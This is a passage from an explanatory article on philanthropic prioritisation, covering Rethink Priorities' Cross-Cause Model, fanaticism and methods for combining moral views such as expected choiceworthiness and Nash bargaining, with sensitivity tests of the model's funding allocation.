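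The current version has two factors for each period, and the periods are now 0–4, 5–9, 10–19, 20–99, 100–499 and 500+ years. The wash-out factor covers the possibility that effects fade, or that the future is smaller than the estimates assume. For example, if a new government repeals an animal welfare law after 30 years, the law's benefit shrinks towards zero but doesn't become a harm. The cluelessness factor covers effects whose direction nobody can judge. Saving a child's life changes who is born in later centuries, what they eat and which wars they fight, and any guess about whether these changes are good or bad may be arbitrary.

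A clueless donor can't put precise odds on a grant's long-run effect. If +10 and −10 were known to be equally likely, the expected value would be zero, as in a fair gamble. But if the chance of +10 could be anything from 40% to 60%, the expected value could be anything from −2 to +2. Adding a predictable near-term benefit of 1 gives a total between −1 and +3, so the donor still can't say whether the grant does good. A cluelessness factor of zero leaves out the long-run effect and scores the grant at 1, whereas an ambiguity-averse donor might score it at −1. Leaving out the long-run effect bases the decision only on the consequences that people can predict, which may be the smaller part.

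The data on how quickly predictions get worse cover much shorter periods. One report in the 2023 series used trials in development economics to estimate how uncertainty grows over 1 to 20 years, and found a gradual increase. This finding supports giving less weight to later estimates, but provides little evidence about effects 500 years away.

The separate factors also fix a problem that Duffy pointed out at launch. A single time factor couldn't distinguish cluelessness from the moral view that creating future people has no value in itself. In the current version, users can represent that moral view with a worldview that gives little or no weight to life-years enabled, and use the time factors for doubts about prediction.

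Because small factors make so little difference, the launch version used separate worldviews to limit the influence of the far future. Five of its 14 worldviews, with 30% of the credence, ignored everything after the first 100 years. Merging them with the others into one worldview with a last factor of 0.7 would have left far-future effects dominating the allocation. Keeping them separate meant that near-term results determined these five worldviews' part of the allocation, under the methods that give each worldview separate influence.

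### Tiny chances of vast value

Maximizing expected value implies giving up any sure benefit, however large, for even a tiny chance of a big enough prize. Philosophers call this fanaticism. In the best-known example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to have magical powers and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow in exchange for your wallet. If you think there is any chance the stranger is telling the truth, a large enough promise gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value.

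Davis and Wildeford (2023), in *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that strictly maximising expected value would mean funding strange projects, such as improving the welfare of protons in case they have any, over even familiar long shots such as preventing extinction. They think people who dismiss such ideas are in practice rounding tiny probabilities down to zero.

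The case for accepting fanaticism starts from a series of choices that each look easy. Suppose you can save one life for certain. A 99% chance of saving ten lives seems clearly better. Giving up 1% of the remaining chance in order to save a hundred seems better again. After about 1,150 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in 100,000, though each step seemed an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas (2021) argue that any theory must imply that the final gamble is better than saving one life for certain, that some step offering an enormously larger payoff at a slightly lower probability is not an improvement, or that a series of improvements need not be an improvement overall. Wilkinson (2021) defends fanaticism as the least bad option.

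Ignoring small chances also goes wrong when many people do it. If a million donors each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of preventing a disaster and all of them round it down to zero, together they give up a 63% chance of preventing one. Davis and Wildeford also point out that, with a threshold, a chance of 1 in 100 billion might count for nothing while a chance of 1.0000001 in 100 billion dominates the decision. The Cross-Cause Model's curve avoids a sudden jump at its threshold, but it still gives no weight to outcomes above the 99.9th percentile. A grant that has a 1-in-2,000 chance of preventing a pandemic that would kill 50 million people, and otherwise does nothing, saves 25,000 lives in expectation but has an upside-sceptical score of zero.

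Risk-weighted rules don't remove fanaticism either, as Davis and Wildeford acknowledge. With squared probabilities, a one-in-a-billion chance of 10³² life-years still scores 10¹⁴, far more than any health fund would. These rules also give odd results. A donor who squares probabilities is indifferent between 50 units for certain and a 71% chance of 100, since both score 50. But if a coin toss decides which one the donor gets, the score falls to 43. St. Jules replied under Davis and Wildeford's post that expected value has similar trouble. When prizes can grow without limit, it breaks the principle of continuity, which rounding down also breaks.

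The commenter Marcel D defended expected value by arguing that people apply it carelessly. Someone who considers a tiny chance that an action does vast good should also consider the tiny chance that it does vast harm. Tiny probabilities based on a hunch also tend to shrink after further study, because the person who raises a possibility usually presents the evidence in its favour first. These are good reasons to refuse in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises a vast reward in exchange for your wallet. They help less with existential risk, because researchers have studied both sides and still disagree, and the chances of good and harm would have to cancel almost exactly to leave a modest result.

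Tarsney (2020) takes a position between the two sides. In his view, donors must prefer one option to another only when it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. When donors are very uncertain about how good the rest of the world is, this rule often favors the same option as maximizing expected value, but it lets them ignore the most extreme long shots. Tarsney regards existential-risk work as a borderline case.

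Davis and Wildeford conclude that none of the rules is clearly best, and that a donor would need to be unreasonably confident in one of them, possibly more than 90%, before the others stopped mattering. In one illustration they give 25% each to expected value, expected value with rounding down, Buchak's rule and weighted linear utility. They calculate results under several rules and look for options that do well under most of them.

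## Combining moral views that disagree

A donor with some credence in each of several worldviews has several rankings of the same funds. An aggregation method combines the worldviews' evaluations of the funds with the donor's credence in each worldview to produce one allocation. Philosophers have proposed many such methods, and given the same inputs, one method can put all the money into one cause while another puts it all into a different cause.

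An example with invented scores shows how they differ. A donor can fund health, animals or the prevention of catastrophes, and gives some credence to each of three moral views. Each score is how much good a dollar given to one cause does, according to one view.

| View | Credence | Health | Animals | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 |

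View 1 puts most weight on people alive today, view 2 gives animals a lot of weight, and view 3 gives the far future full weight. Returns stay constant, so diminishing returns cannot explain any spreading of the money by a method.

### Following the likeliest view

The simplest method, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to follow the view with the highest credence. View 1 has half the credence, so health gets all the money. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already do this when they call themselves utilitarians or Kantians and try to live accordingly. The method also doesn't require comparing one theory's scores with another's.

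Critics object that it ignores how much is at stake under each view. Health scores 8 points higher than catastrophe prevention under view 1, while catastrophe prevention scores 9,990 points higher than health under view 3. Gustafsson replies that this comparison assumes a point means the same in both views, and moral theories usually provide no way to convert between their points.

The result also depends on how the donor counts views. Suppose view 1 comes in two versions with a credence of 0.25 each, which agree about these three causes but disagree about how much extra weight the very poor should get. View 2 now has the highest credence, 0.3, and the whole budget moves from health to animals. In 2014 Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as versions of the same theory only if the donor is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. The two versions of view 1 might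 disagree about some later grant, so under this rule they count separately and the budget still goes to animals. Gustafsson thinks this dependence on counting is no objection to the method anyway, because if critics have good grounds for merging the two versions, the method can adopt their better way of counting.

He now rejects the method for a different reason. Suppose a donor gives two theories a credence of 0.5 each and is about to read an argument that will raise one of them to 0.6, without knowing which. The donor will then choose between a bold grant, worth 5 according to the theory that the argument supports and 1 according to the other, and a safe grant, worth 4 according to both. A donor who follows My Favourite Theory will always pick the bold grant. But if the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so the expected value of this policy under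 that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. The same is true of the second theory. Under either theory, the donor therefore does worse in expectation than by always choosing the safe grant.

Making the value of the grants depend on the argument's content is artificial, but Gustafsson also gives a more complex case that avoids this. The problem matters to any fund that plans to revise its credences as research comes in. Gustafsson shows that it also affects one of the voting methods and the normalised scores described below.

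### Splitting the money by credence

Another simple method gives each view a share of the budget equal to the credence in it, and spends that share on whatever is best according to that view. In the example, health gets 50%, animals 30% and catastrophe prevention 20%. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this intuitive and believe that many other people do too. They say that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Coefficient Giving's split between worldviews is similar, though it follows no formula. The method needs no exchange rate between theories, and a small change in credence moves only a small sum.

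But deciding how to spend each view's share separately can waste money. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor, Jane, who is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating people is bad. The best use of her money is a fertility programme under the first theory and contraception under the second. If she gives half to each, the two programmes cancel out. Giving all of it to malaria nets would be better under both theories, although nets are not the top choice under either.

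Splitting also misses good compromises even when nothing cancels out. Suppose the donor in the main example finds a fourth project that scores 8 under view 1, 80 under view 2 and 8,000 under view 3, which is 80% of each view's best score. The 50/30/20 split scores 5.7, 35.4 and about 2,005 points per dollar under the three views, so giving the whole budget to the fourth project would be better under every view. Splitting gives that project nothing because no view ranks it first.

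### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

A theory's choiceworthiness score says how strongly it favours an option. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means averaging these scores across theories, weighted by credence, and choosing the option with the highest average:

expected choiceworthiness = p₁ × score under view 1 + p₂ × score under view 2 + …

In the example, health scores 10, animals 30.7 and catastrophe prevention 2,001.6, so catastrophe prevention gets everything.

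The main argument for this method is an analogy with uncertainty about facts, where the standard advice is to maximise expected value. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, say the same should hold for uncertainty about morality. Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt the analogy because rival moral theories may have no common measure of outcomes, such as the dollars a gambler uses at a casino. They also think a donor torn between moral theories should look for a good compromise rather than the best gamble.

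With raw scores, the method is also fanatical, meaning that a theory the donor hardly believes can determine the decision if the stakes it assigns are high enough. In the example, the credence in view 3 would have to fall below about 0.4% for catastrophe prevention to lose. In the Cross-Cause Model's published run, the gap between scores is so wide that a donor with a credence of one in a trillion trillion in the far-future worldview would still rank Sentinel Bio far above GiveWell's fund. Worldviews that ignore the far future would have almost no influence, whatever their credence. Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that the method inherits this problem from expected value theory.

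In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025) describes a further difficulty, which he credits to Baker. Any theory has an amplified version that ranks actions the same way but on which everything matters far more. Suppose the donor gives a credence of 0.1% to a version of view 1 whose scores are all a million times as high. This adds 10,000 to health's average but only 2,000 to catastrophe prevention's, so health wins. It is hard to be nearly certain that every such theory is false, so the raw method's result can depend on theories that nobody holds.

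### Putting the views on one scale

Raw scores make sense only if the views share a unit, and it is often unclear what that unit would be. Gustafsson gives the example of total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which divides that total by the number of people. In a world of 8 billion people, giving one person one more unit of wellbeing raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. If a unit of total wellbeing counts the same as a unit of average wellbeing, average utilitarianism has almost no influence on most choices, but any other exchange rate looks arbitrary.

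One response is to normalise each view's scores, which means rescaling them so that no view gets extra influence just because its numbers are bigger. The simplest version scores each view's best option 1 and its worst 0.

| View | Health | Animals | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| Average, weighted by credence | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

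Health now gets the whole budget. Another version equalises the standard deviation of each view's scores, and it also favours health here. Both versions prevent amplified theories from dominating, since multiplying all of a view's scores by a million no longer changes the allocation. But all the money still goes to one option, so a moderate change in credence can move all of it. If the donor moves 0.12 of credence from view 1 to view 2, the simpler version gives the whole budget to animals, whereas splitting by credence would move only 12% of the money.

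Normalised scores can also depend on options that nobody wants. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe a grantmaker who receives a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals in the hope of curing migraines. The proposal is plainly worse than others, but including it changes the scale. In the main example, suppose all three views rank a new project last, with a score of −90 under view 1 and 0 under the other two. View 1's scale now stretches down to −90, which makes its other three options look almost equally good. Animals then average 0.76 and health 0.53, so the money moves from health to animals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest excluding any option that is worse than some other option under every view before measuring the spread.

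Normalising also assumes that every view has the same amount at stake, so a view on which the three causes differ little in value gets as much influence as one on which they differ enormously. As with the two envelopes problem, whether this is fair depends on whether the views disagree about facts or values. If view 3 differs from view 1 only in its forecast that humanity will last much longer, the two views share a unit, and rescaling removes real information. If they disagree about whether future people matter, there may be no shared unit to preserve. The worldviews in the Cross-Cause Model combine both kinds of disagreement, so neither raw nor normalised scores suit all of them.

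### Voting

Voting methods need less information. In approval voting, each view's votes go to every option that meets its standard, and the option with the most support wins. The Borda rule gives points by rank. With three options, a view's first choice gets two points, its second gets one and its third gets none. Ranked-choice voting repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to the next choice on each ranking. In all three methods, each view's votes count in proportion to the credence in that view.

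Voting methods can include moral theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another, and William MacAskill has explored them for such theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think voting is a poor fit for theories that do provide scores, because it discards the strength of each preference.

Adding a similar option can also change the winner under the Borda rule. Suppose a view with a credence of 0.6 ranks malaria nets above a campaign for hens, and a view with a credence of 0.4 ranks the campaign above nets. With only these two options, nets win by 0.6 points to 0.4. If a second, weaker campaign for hens is added, the first view ranks it last and the second ranks it just below the original campaign. Nets then get 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 points, while the original campaign gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2, or 1.4, and wins, even though both views rank the new campaign below the original.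 A funder could therefore change the outcome by listing one type of project under several names.

Approval voting needs a threshold for what counts as good enough. When Rethink Priorities built a version, it had to decide how close an allocation must come to a moral view's ideal to count as approved under that view. Davis writes that this question has no natural answer.

### Nash bargaining

A further approach treats the views as negotiators who must agree on how to spend the money. John Nash's theory of bargaining predicts which agreement rational parties would reach. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt a version in which parties with higher credence have more bargaining power. It selects the allocation with the largest value of:

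(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here u is a view's score for the allocation, p is the credence in that view, and d is the view's score for the fallback, the outcome if there is no agreement.

Suppose the fallback is to spend nothing, so that every d is 0. Giving everything to health scores 10 under all three views, and the product is 10. The product is 11 if everything goes to catastrophe prevention and 4 if everything goes to animals. The 50/30/20 split raises it to 31.8. The highest possible value is 32.0, with about 47% for health, 28% for animals and 25% for catastrophe prevention. Catastrophe prevention gets more than 20% partly because it also has some value under view 1, so each dollar moved there from health loses only 8 of its 10 points under that view.

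The method favours compromise because doubling one view's score raises the product by the same proportion however high that score already is. Multiplying all of a view's scores by 1,000 therefore leaves the allocation unchanged, so the scores don't need a common unit. Raising only view 3's score for catastrophe prevention from 10,000 to 10 million would still leave the split at about 47/28/25. The method would also give the entire budget to the fourth project, a good compromise that achieves 80% of every view's best score.

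The fallback is hard to choose because the negotiation is imaginary, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. If the fallback for each view is instead its own worst option, the allocation becomes about 52/26/22. Kaczmarek and colleagues prefer a third fallback, in which each view owns a share of the money equal to its credence and can spend it alone. The views then depart from the 50/30/20 split only if a deal benefits them. No deal could benefit all three views in the main example, so the split stays at 50/30/20. In Jane's case, the two theories agree to fund malaria nets. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) and *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd, 2022) had each developed this idea of dividing resources by credence and letting the theories bargain.

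The table compares the methods, with each cause's share of the budget in per cent.

| Method | Health | Animals | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest view | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Splitting by credence | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, raw | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, each view scaled from 0 to 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining, fallback of no spending | 47 | 28 | 25 |
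| Nash bargaining, fallback of each view's worst option | 52 | 26 | 22 |
| Nash bargaining, fallback of splitting by credence | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find two problems with bargaining that changing the fallback doesn't fix. The first is that its advice depends on whether the donor makes decisions one at a time or together. In their example, Jenny is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give money to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. The first choice matters enormously under common-sense morality and only slightly under utilitarianism, and the second is the reverse. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin both times. If she bargains over both at once, she should follow each theory on the choice where it has more at stake,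 so she kills nobody and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. The second answer is clearly better, but nobody can bargain over every decision of a lifetime at once. A fund has the same problem when it runs its model on one year's money at a time.

The second problem is that the method ranks splitting a budget in half and tossing a coin for all of it equally, because each view's expected score is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. By the time the paper appeared in a journal in 2024, they considered the question open.

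### How far the methods disagree

Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool lets users compare several of these methods. The tool defines each worldview by its attitude to risk and by ratings from 0 to 1 for how much various things matter, such as different kinds of animals, future people, pleasure and pain, and justice. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives humans full weight and animals none, gives weight to justice but not pleasure, and is strongly risk-averse. The tool includes 19 invented projects. For each one, Rethink Priorities set how its benefits divide among the things that might matter, how large they would be if the project succeeded, and how likely it is to fail or backfire. The tool then calculates how strongly each worldview supports each project, and gives each worldview delegates in proportion to the user's credence in it.

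To see what the effective altruism movement might choose, Rethink Priorities built a moral parliament from a 2019 survey in which about two-thirds of respondents identified as utilitarians. The parliament chose among three projects each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Following the most likely view favoured catastrophic risk. Maximising expected choiceworthiness funded work on AI and shrimp, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp. Approval voting spread the money more widely. Nash bargaining and splitting the money by credence gave very similar results, and spread it most widely.

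The methods also respond differently when a cost-effectiveness estimate changes, so an error in one can matter a great deal under one method and very little under another. One of the invented projects, the Cassandra Fund, would raise public awareness of threats to human survival. In a parliament that represented every worldview equally, it did badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities made its potential benefits ten times as large, it did well under the first two but still failed under approval voting.

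Davis used the tool for a more systematic test. He ran every method on several sets of credences, including equal credence in every theory, equal credence in consequentialist theories only (those that judge actions by their results), and uneven credences that favoured popular theories. With the same inputs, different methods could give any of the three cause areas at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it. He then added one project to reduce the worst practices in pest control. When only consequentialist theories had delegates, this changed the Borda result substantially and the other results slightly.

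Davis concludes that the choice of method may matter more than that of moral theory, at least for people who spread their credence over many theories. He also thinks the arguments for any one method are weak. The first book on the subject appeared only around 2000. Each method also has many variants. Someone using Nash bargaining, for example, must decide whether to bargain with a view that demands the whole budget or exclude it.

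These runs are good evidence that the methods can disagree radically, but weaker evidence of how much they would disagree over real funds. The projects are invented, and Rethink Priorities chose their default sizes partly so that each worldview would rank them in an intuitive order. Giving equal credence to every theory in the tool also lets its designers influence the result by choosing which theories to include. But the disagreement doesn't depend on unusual inputs, since the main example uses three simple views, and one method gives everything to health while another gives everything to catastrophe prevention.

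### Averaging the methods

The Cross-Cause Model averages the allocations from six methods, including Nash bargaining and expected choiceworthiness (it used nine methods at launch). Rethink Priorities sets its credences in methods separately from its credences in worldviews, and thinks no single method deserves more than half of the credence. It says in its FAQ that it prioritizes bargaining methods to prevent one extreme view from taking over the budget. Davis has said he chose the methods. Rethink Priorities also commissioned a report on the subject from Lloyd.

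In the main example, a donor might give equal credence to five methods: the first four in the table and Nash bargaining with a fallback of no spending. The average allocation is 59% for health, 12% for animals and 29% for catastrophe prevention. If the donor drops expected choiceworthiness with raw scores, which gives everything to catastrophe prevention, the average becomes 74%, 15% and 11%. Most of the money for catastrophe prevention therefore came from that one method. The list of methods is a choice, just like the list of worldviews, and Rethink Priorities' change from nine methods to six could have moved money even if nothing else had changed.

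Averaging is the same procedure as splitting the money by credence, applied to methods instead of moral views. A donor who doubts that splitting is the right way to handle moral views has the same reason to doubt averaging. Each method's allocation is also set without accounting for the others, as happens with moral views when each view's share is spent separately. For example, Nash bargaining sets aside 25% for catastrophe prevention to satisfy view 3, without allowing for the money that raw expected choiceworthiness will add. A donor who is unsure about averaging could average over different ways of combining methods, but the same doubt would apply to that average, and so on without end.

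It does less damage there, however. If the donor moves 0.1 of credence from one method to another, at most 10% of the budget moves. Under raw expected choiceworthiness, a much smaller change in credence in one worldview can move the whole budget. How the donor combines the methods can also matter less than which method they choose. Suppose the donor gives Nash bargaining a credence of 0.4 and the other four methods 0.15 each. Averaging gives 56/16/28, while following only the likeliest method gives 47/28/25. These splits differ by at most 12 percentage points for any cause, whereas the methods' allocations to health and to catastrophe prevention differ by as much as 100.

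Averaging therefore gives a fund a stable allocation that no single method controls. It doesn't show that the allocation is right, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges there is no uniquely correct way to combine worldviews. Davis takes the uncertainty as a reason to diversify, but says he has not made the full case for doing so. Someone with strong reasons to trust one method would do better to follow it.

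### Theories that are hard to score

Every method in the model requires a numerical score for each fund under each worldview. This suits consequentialist theories, under which one can usually add up an action's results, but not deontology, a family of theories based on duties and rights. A deontologist may hold that no number of small benefits can justify a serious wrong to one person, or that keeping a promise matters whatever the consequences. Rethink Priorities says that its duty-based worldviews are better understood as proxies, meant to reproduce what these theories would recommend without following their reasoning.

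Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, shows that moral theories also differ in structure. Some score options, some only rank them, and some only sort them into permissible and impermissible. No single method of combining them suits all three kinds. A modeller can invent the missing scores, discard information until every theory has the same simple form, or combine similar theories first and then combine the results. Tarsney tentatively prefers the last approach as the least bad. Rethink Priorities' proxies are closer to the first, since they give scores to theories that may not contain any.

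Invented scores can rank options that a theory treats as equally good. Tarsney describes an extreme libertarian view in which morality consists only of prohibitions, and every other choice is equally good. If all eight funds respect people's rights, this view gives no reason to prefer one over another, so the allocation can depend entirely on the other worldviews. A proxy that counts only humans and penalizes risk would instead assign part of the budget to health.

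Some theories might also reject the methods for combining moral views. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Davis speculates that Scanlon would not accept a method that lets many small claims outweigh one person's strong claim.

The model leaves out some theories altogether, including virtue ethics, which bases right action on what a person of good character would do, and the capabilities approach, in which a society is judged by what its members are able to do and be. Rethink Priorities hopes to add both. A commenter on its launch announcement, called Benton, raised another omission, W. D. Ross's theory that people have several basic duties and must weigh them case by case. Benton preferred this theory and had much less credence in consequentialism than the 60% in the model's published inputs. The person who replied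 pointed Benton to the advanced mode, where users can define their own worldviews, and hoped Ross's theory would fit.

The model cannot represent part of Ross's view. The duties Ross lists include making up for harm one has caused, so a donor whose fortune came from leaded paint would have a special reason to help children with lead poisoning. The model can give more weight to a kind of benefit or beneficiary, but it has no input for what a particular donor owes to particular people. Such a donor could first set aside money to meet those duties, then use the model to divide the rest. Rethink Priorities says the model is meant for people who broadly accept that the aim of giving is to do as much good as possible.

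## Testing an allocation and judging what it supports

A donor who follows a published allocation needs to know what is in it and how easily it could have been different. Rethink Priorities last revised the Cross-Cause Fund's launch split on 18 May 2026. In comments on the announcement, Chris quoted animal welfare's share as 46% and Laing quoted the EA Animal Welfare Fund's share as 13%. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

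| Funds | Share in May 2026 | Amount from $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 13% | $26 million |
| The Navigation Fund's two animal funds | 33% | $66 million |
| The five health and catastrophe funds | 54% | $108 million |

Rethink Priorities displays the current split on the fund's homepage and changes it from time to time, so these figures describe only the launch version. In November 2026 Rethink Priorities still described animal welfare's share as relatively large. It explained that most of the individuals who can plausibly suffer are animals, that some projects help very many of them cheaply, and that the results are easier to observe than a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Animal welfare doesn't get all the money, partly because some worldviews value future people highly or give animals little weight.

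The model's aggregation methods, AI discount and worldview inputs have changed since May. Webster still described the older AI discount when reporting the first distribution, so Rethink Priorities probably used the older design to divide that $700,000.

Rethink Priorities keeps a public log of changes to its model and errors it finds, but a list of changes doesn't show how much money each one moved. Measuring that would require rerunning the old version and adding one change at a time. The result could still depend on the order in which the changes are added, because two changes that have no effect separately can move money together.

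### Changing the inputs

The earlier comparison between a hen campaign and a health programme shows how this can happen. The campaign achieved 0.1 human-equivalent years per dollar and the health programme 0.01. The table changes one of the campaign's inputs at a time, using invented ranges.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Human-equivalent years per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hens per dollar | 10 | 5 to 12 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
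| Share of suffering averted | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Probability of moral status | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.06 to 0.18 |
| Conditional moral weight | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.02 to 0.5 |

No single change puts the health programme ahead. But with all four inputs at the bottom of their ranges, the campaign achieves only 0.003, less than a third of what the health programme achieves. Testing the inputs one at a time would miss this reversal.

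A flip value is the value of an input at which the ranking changes. The conditional weight has to fall to 0.01 before the health programme catches up if the other inputs are at their starting values, but only to about 0.07 if they are at the bottom of their ranges. A flip value therefore means little unless the modeller also gives the values of the other inputs.

A simulation can vary all four inputs at once by drawing each at random from its range, treating equal percentage changes as equally likely. The health programme then comes out ahead in about one run in 40. The conditional weight accounts for roughly three-quarters of the variation in the result (on a logarithmic scale), so more research on hens per dollar would do little to settle this comparison.

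The figure of one in 40 mixes facts with values, though. The health programme wins about 27% of the runs if a donor is sure that the conditional weight is 0.02, and none of them if the donor is sure that it is 0.1. Reporting the results separately for each moral weight is more useful, because donors can then look up the result that matches their own values.

### Changing the method

Rethink Priorities has published a comparison that changes only the aggregation method. It allocates $10 million using two worldviews that count only humans and include the far future. One has 20% credence and is neutral about risk, and the other has 80% credence and is upside-sceptical, meaning it discounts the most extreme benefits. Splitting the money by credence gives $8 million to GiveWell's fund and $2 million to Sentinel Bio, while maximising expected choiceworthiness gives all $10 million to Sentinel Bio.

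Rethink Priorities comments that the sceptical worldview's 80% credence makes no practical difference under the second method. That is true at 80%, but by its own scores a somewhat higher credence would change the allocation. Sentinel Bio scores 1.12 × 10³¹ under the neutral worldview and −5.18 × 10²⁹ under the sceptical one, so its average falls below zero when the credence in the neutral worldview drops below about 4.4%. Lowering that credence from 5% to 4% therefore moves the whole budget from Sentinel Bio to GiveWell's fund. If the donor splits the money by credence instead, the same change moves $100,000.

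A larger run divides $100 million among three groups of worldviews, again by credence.

| Worldviews | Credence | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only, far future, neutral about risk | 45% | $27 million to biosecurity, $18 million to nuclear policy |
| High weights for animals, upside-sceptical | 40% | $20 million to cage-free campaigns, $12 million to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, $8 million to other farm animal work |
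| Humans only, upside-sceptical | 15% | $15 million to GiveWell's fund |

Each cause's share equals the credence in the worldviews that favour it. Halving the estimate of hens per dollar might move money between the three animal funds, but animals would still get 40% unless a fund for another cause became the best choice under the second group of worldviews. An allocation can therefore stay the same because most changes in the estimates don't affect it, so its stability is not evidence that the estimates are right.

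### Why a larger AI discount moved little money

Chris doubted that 46% should go to ordinary animal projects when AI might soon make them pointless. Davis replied that raising the launch version's AI discount from 40% to 90% didn't substantially change the share for animals and directed little extra money to AI safety. Catastrophe funds as a whole received less, probably because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work.

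Davis attributed this to how attitudes to risk, diminishing returns, cost-effectiveness and aggregation interact. A donor who dislikes long shots will still dislike them when everything else becomes less effective.

The published scores, which include no AI discount, illustrate this. Under the risk-neutral worldview, Sentinel Bio scores about ten times as high as Longview's AI fund. Cutting Sentinel Bio's score by 40% leaves it about six times as high, and cutting it by 90% makes the two almost equal. The AI fund could then gain money from that worldview, but mainly at the expense of biosecurity and nuclear policy. Under the upside-sceptical worldview, the AI fund gains nothing, because its score is far below zero and the health funds' scores stay positive even after a 90% cut.

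This is good evidence that the exact size of the uniform discount mattered little in the launch version. It doesn't show that AI progress matters little, because a uniform discount can't represent AI helping some projects and ruining others. Davis pointed out that animal funds can change what they support, and that AI might make monitoring farm conditions much cheaper. Chris thought organisations adapt more slowly than that. Someone would have to repeat the test with the current version's separate multipliers to know whether the result still holds.

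### Other results, and an analysis still to come

Giving weight to the far future favours the catastrophe funds under a risk-neutral worldview, but it can count against them when the donor is risk-averse. Duffy explained that a highly risk-averse donor who gives effects after year 500 a weight of 1% might avoid some of those funds, because even a small chance of making extinction likelier would then matter a great deal. This weight should therefore be tested under more than one attitude to risk.

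Rethink Priorities' estimate for GiveWell's fund could be double what it should be, and the published scores show what might happen if it were corrected. Under the upside-sceptical worldview, GiveWell's fund ranks first, but it would fall behind the Lead Exposure Action Fund if its score dropped by more than 14%. Halving the score would therefore send the first money to the lead fund, assuming that fund's estimate has no similar error. Animal and catastrophe funds would gain nothing under that worldview. The effect on the full allocation also depends on how the correction changes the results under the other worldviews.

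Rethink Priorities has less confidence in its division of money among the catastrophe funds than in the rest of the split. This is because the nuclear fund scores only slightly below Sentinel Bio under the neutral worldview, so a tiny change in the assumed sources of extinction risk can reverse their order. Small changes in the moral weights given to invertebrates can also move a lot of money within animal welfare, because the projects affect so many invertebrates.

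At launch, Rethink Priorities said it would soon release a detailed sensitivity analysis. By mid-November 2026 it had not published one, and its FAQ still described the analysis as in preparation. The FAQ also lists sensitivity analysis among the team's protections against overconfidence, but donors can't benefit from that protection until they can see the results.

Meanwhile, they can run their own tests with Donor Compass. Its quiz has four main questions. The advanced mode shows all the inputs side by side and lets the user choose one aggregation method or combine several. A user can note the default result, change one input, record the new result, and restore the default before changing another. A separate tool, the Rethink Priorities Data Viewer, lets users compare versions of the cost-effectiveness data.

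Changing inputs by hand is a good way to find a few that matter, but 50 inputs make 1,225 pairs, which is too many to test by hand. The introduction to Rethink Priorities' *Donor Compass* recommends the default allocation for most donors and presents the tool as a way to explore one's own values. Donors who plan to follow the default have just as much reason to use the tool, since they would otherwise be relying on inputs whose influence they haven't seen.

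### Errors that these tests miss

Finding a missing effect or a mistaken formula requires red teaming, which means looking for faults in the whole argument, because changing an input can't reveal either one. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) reports that GiveWell red teamed its four top charities in 2023. The staff found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. They thought fixing these might lead GiveWell to make $5 million to $40 million of grants in 2024 that it would not otherwise have made, and to drop a similar amount, out of about $325 million.

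The upper figure is 12% of the total, and it applies to charities that GiveWell had already studied closely. The Cross-Cause Model covers subjects with much weaker evidence, so a similar exercise would probably find more. Grilo's questions about hens per dollar were an exercise of this kind, though small and unpaid.

### What an allocation can show

If the calculation is correct, an allocation shows what follows from a set of assumptions. This can help two donors find the source of a disagreement. If they enter their own values and get very different results, one can copy the other's inputs one at a time and see when the results converge. If copying the weights for animals closes most of the gap, they can stop arguing about malaria nets. They may also find that an input they disagree about makes no difference to where their money should go.

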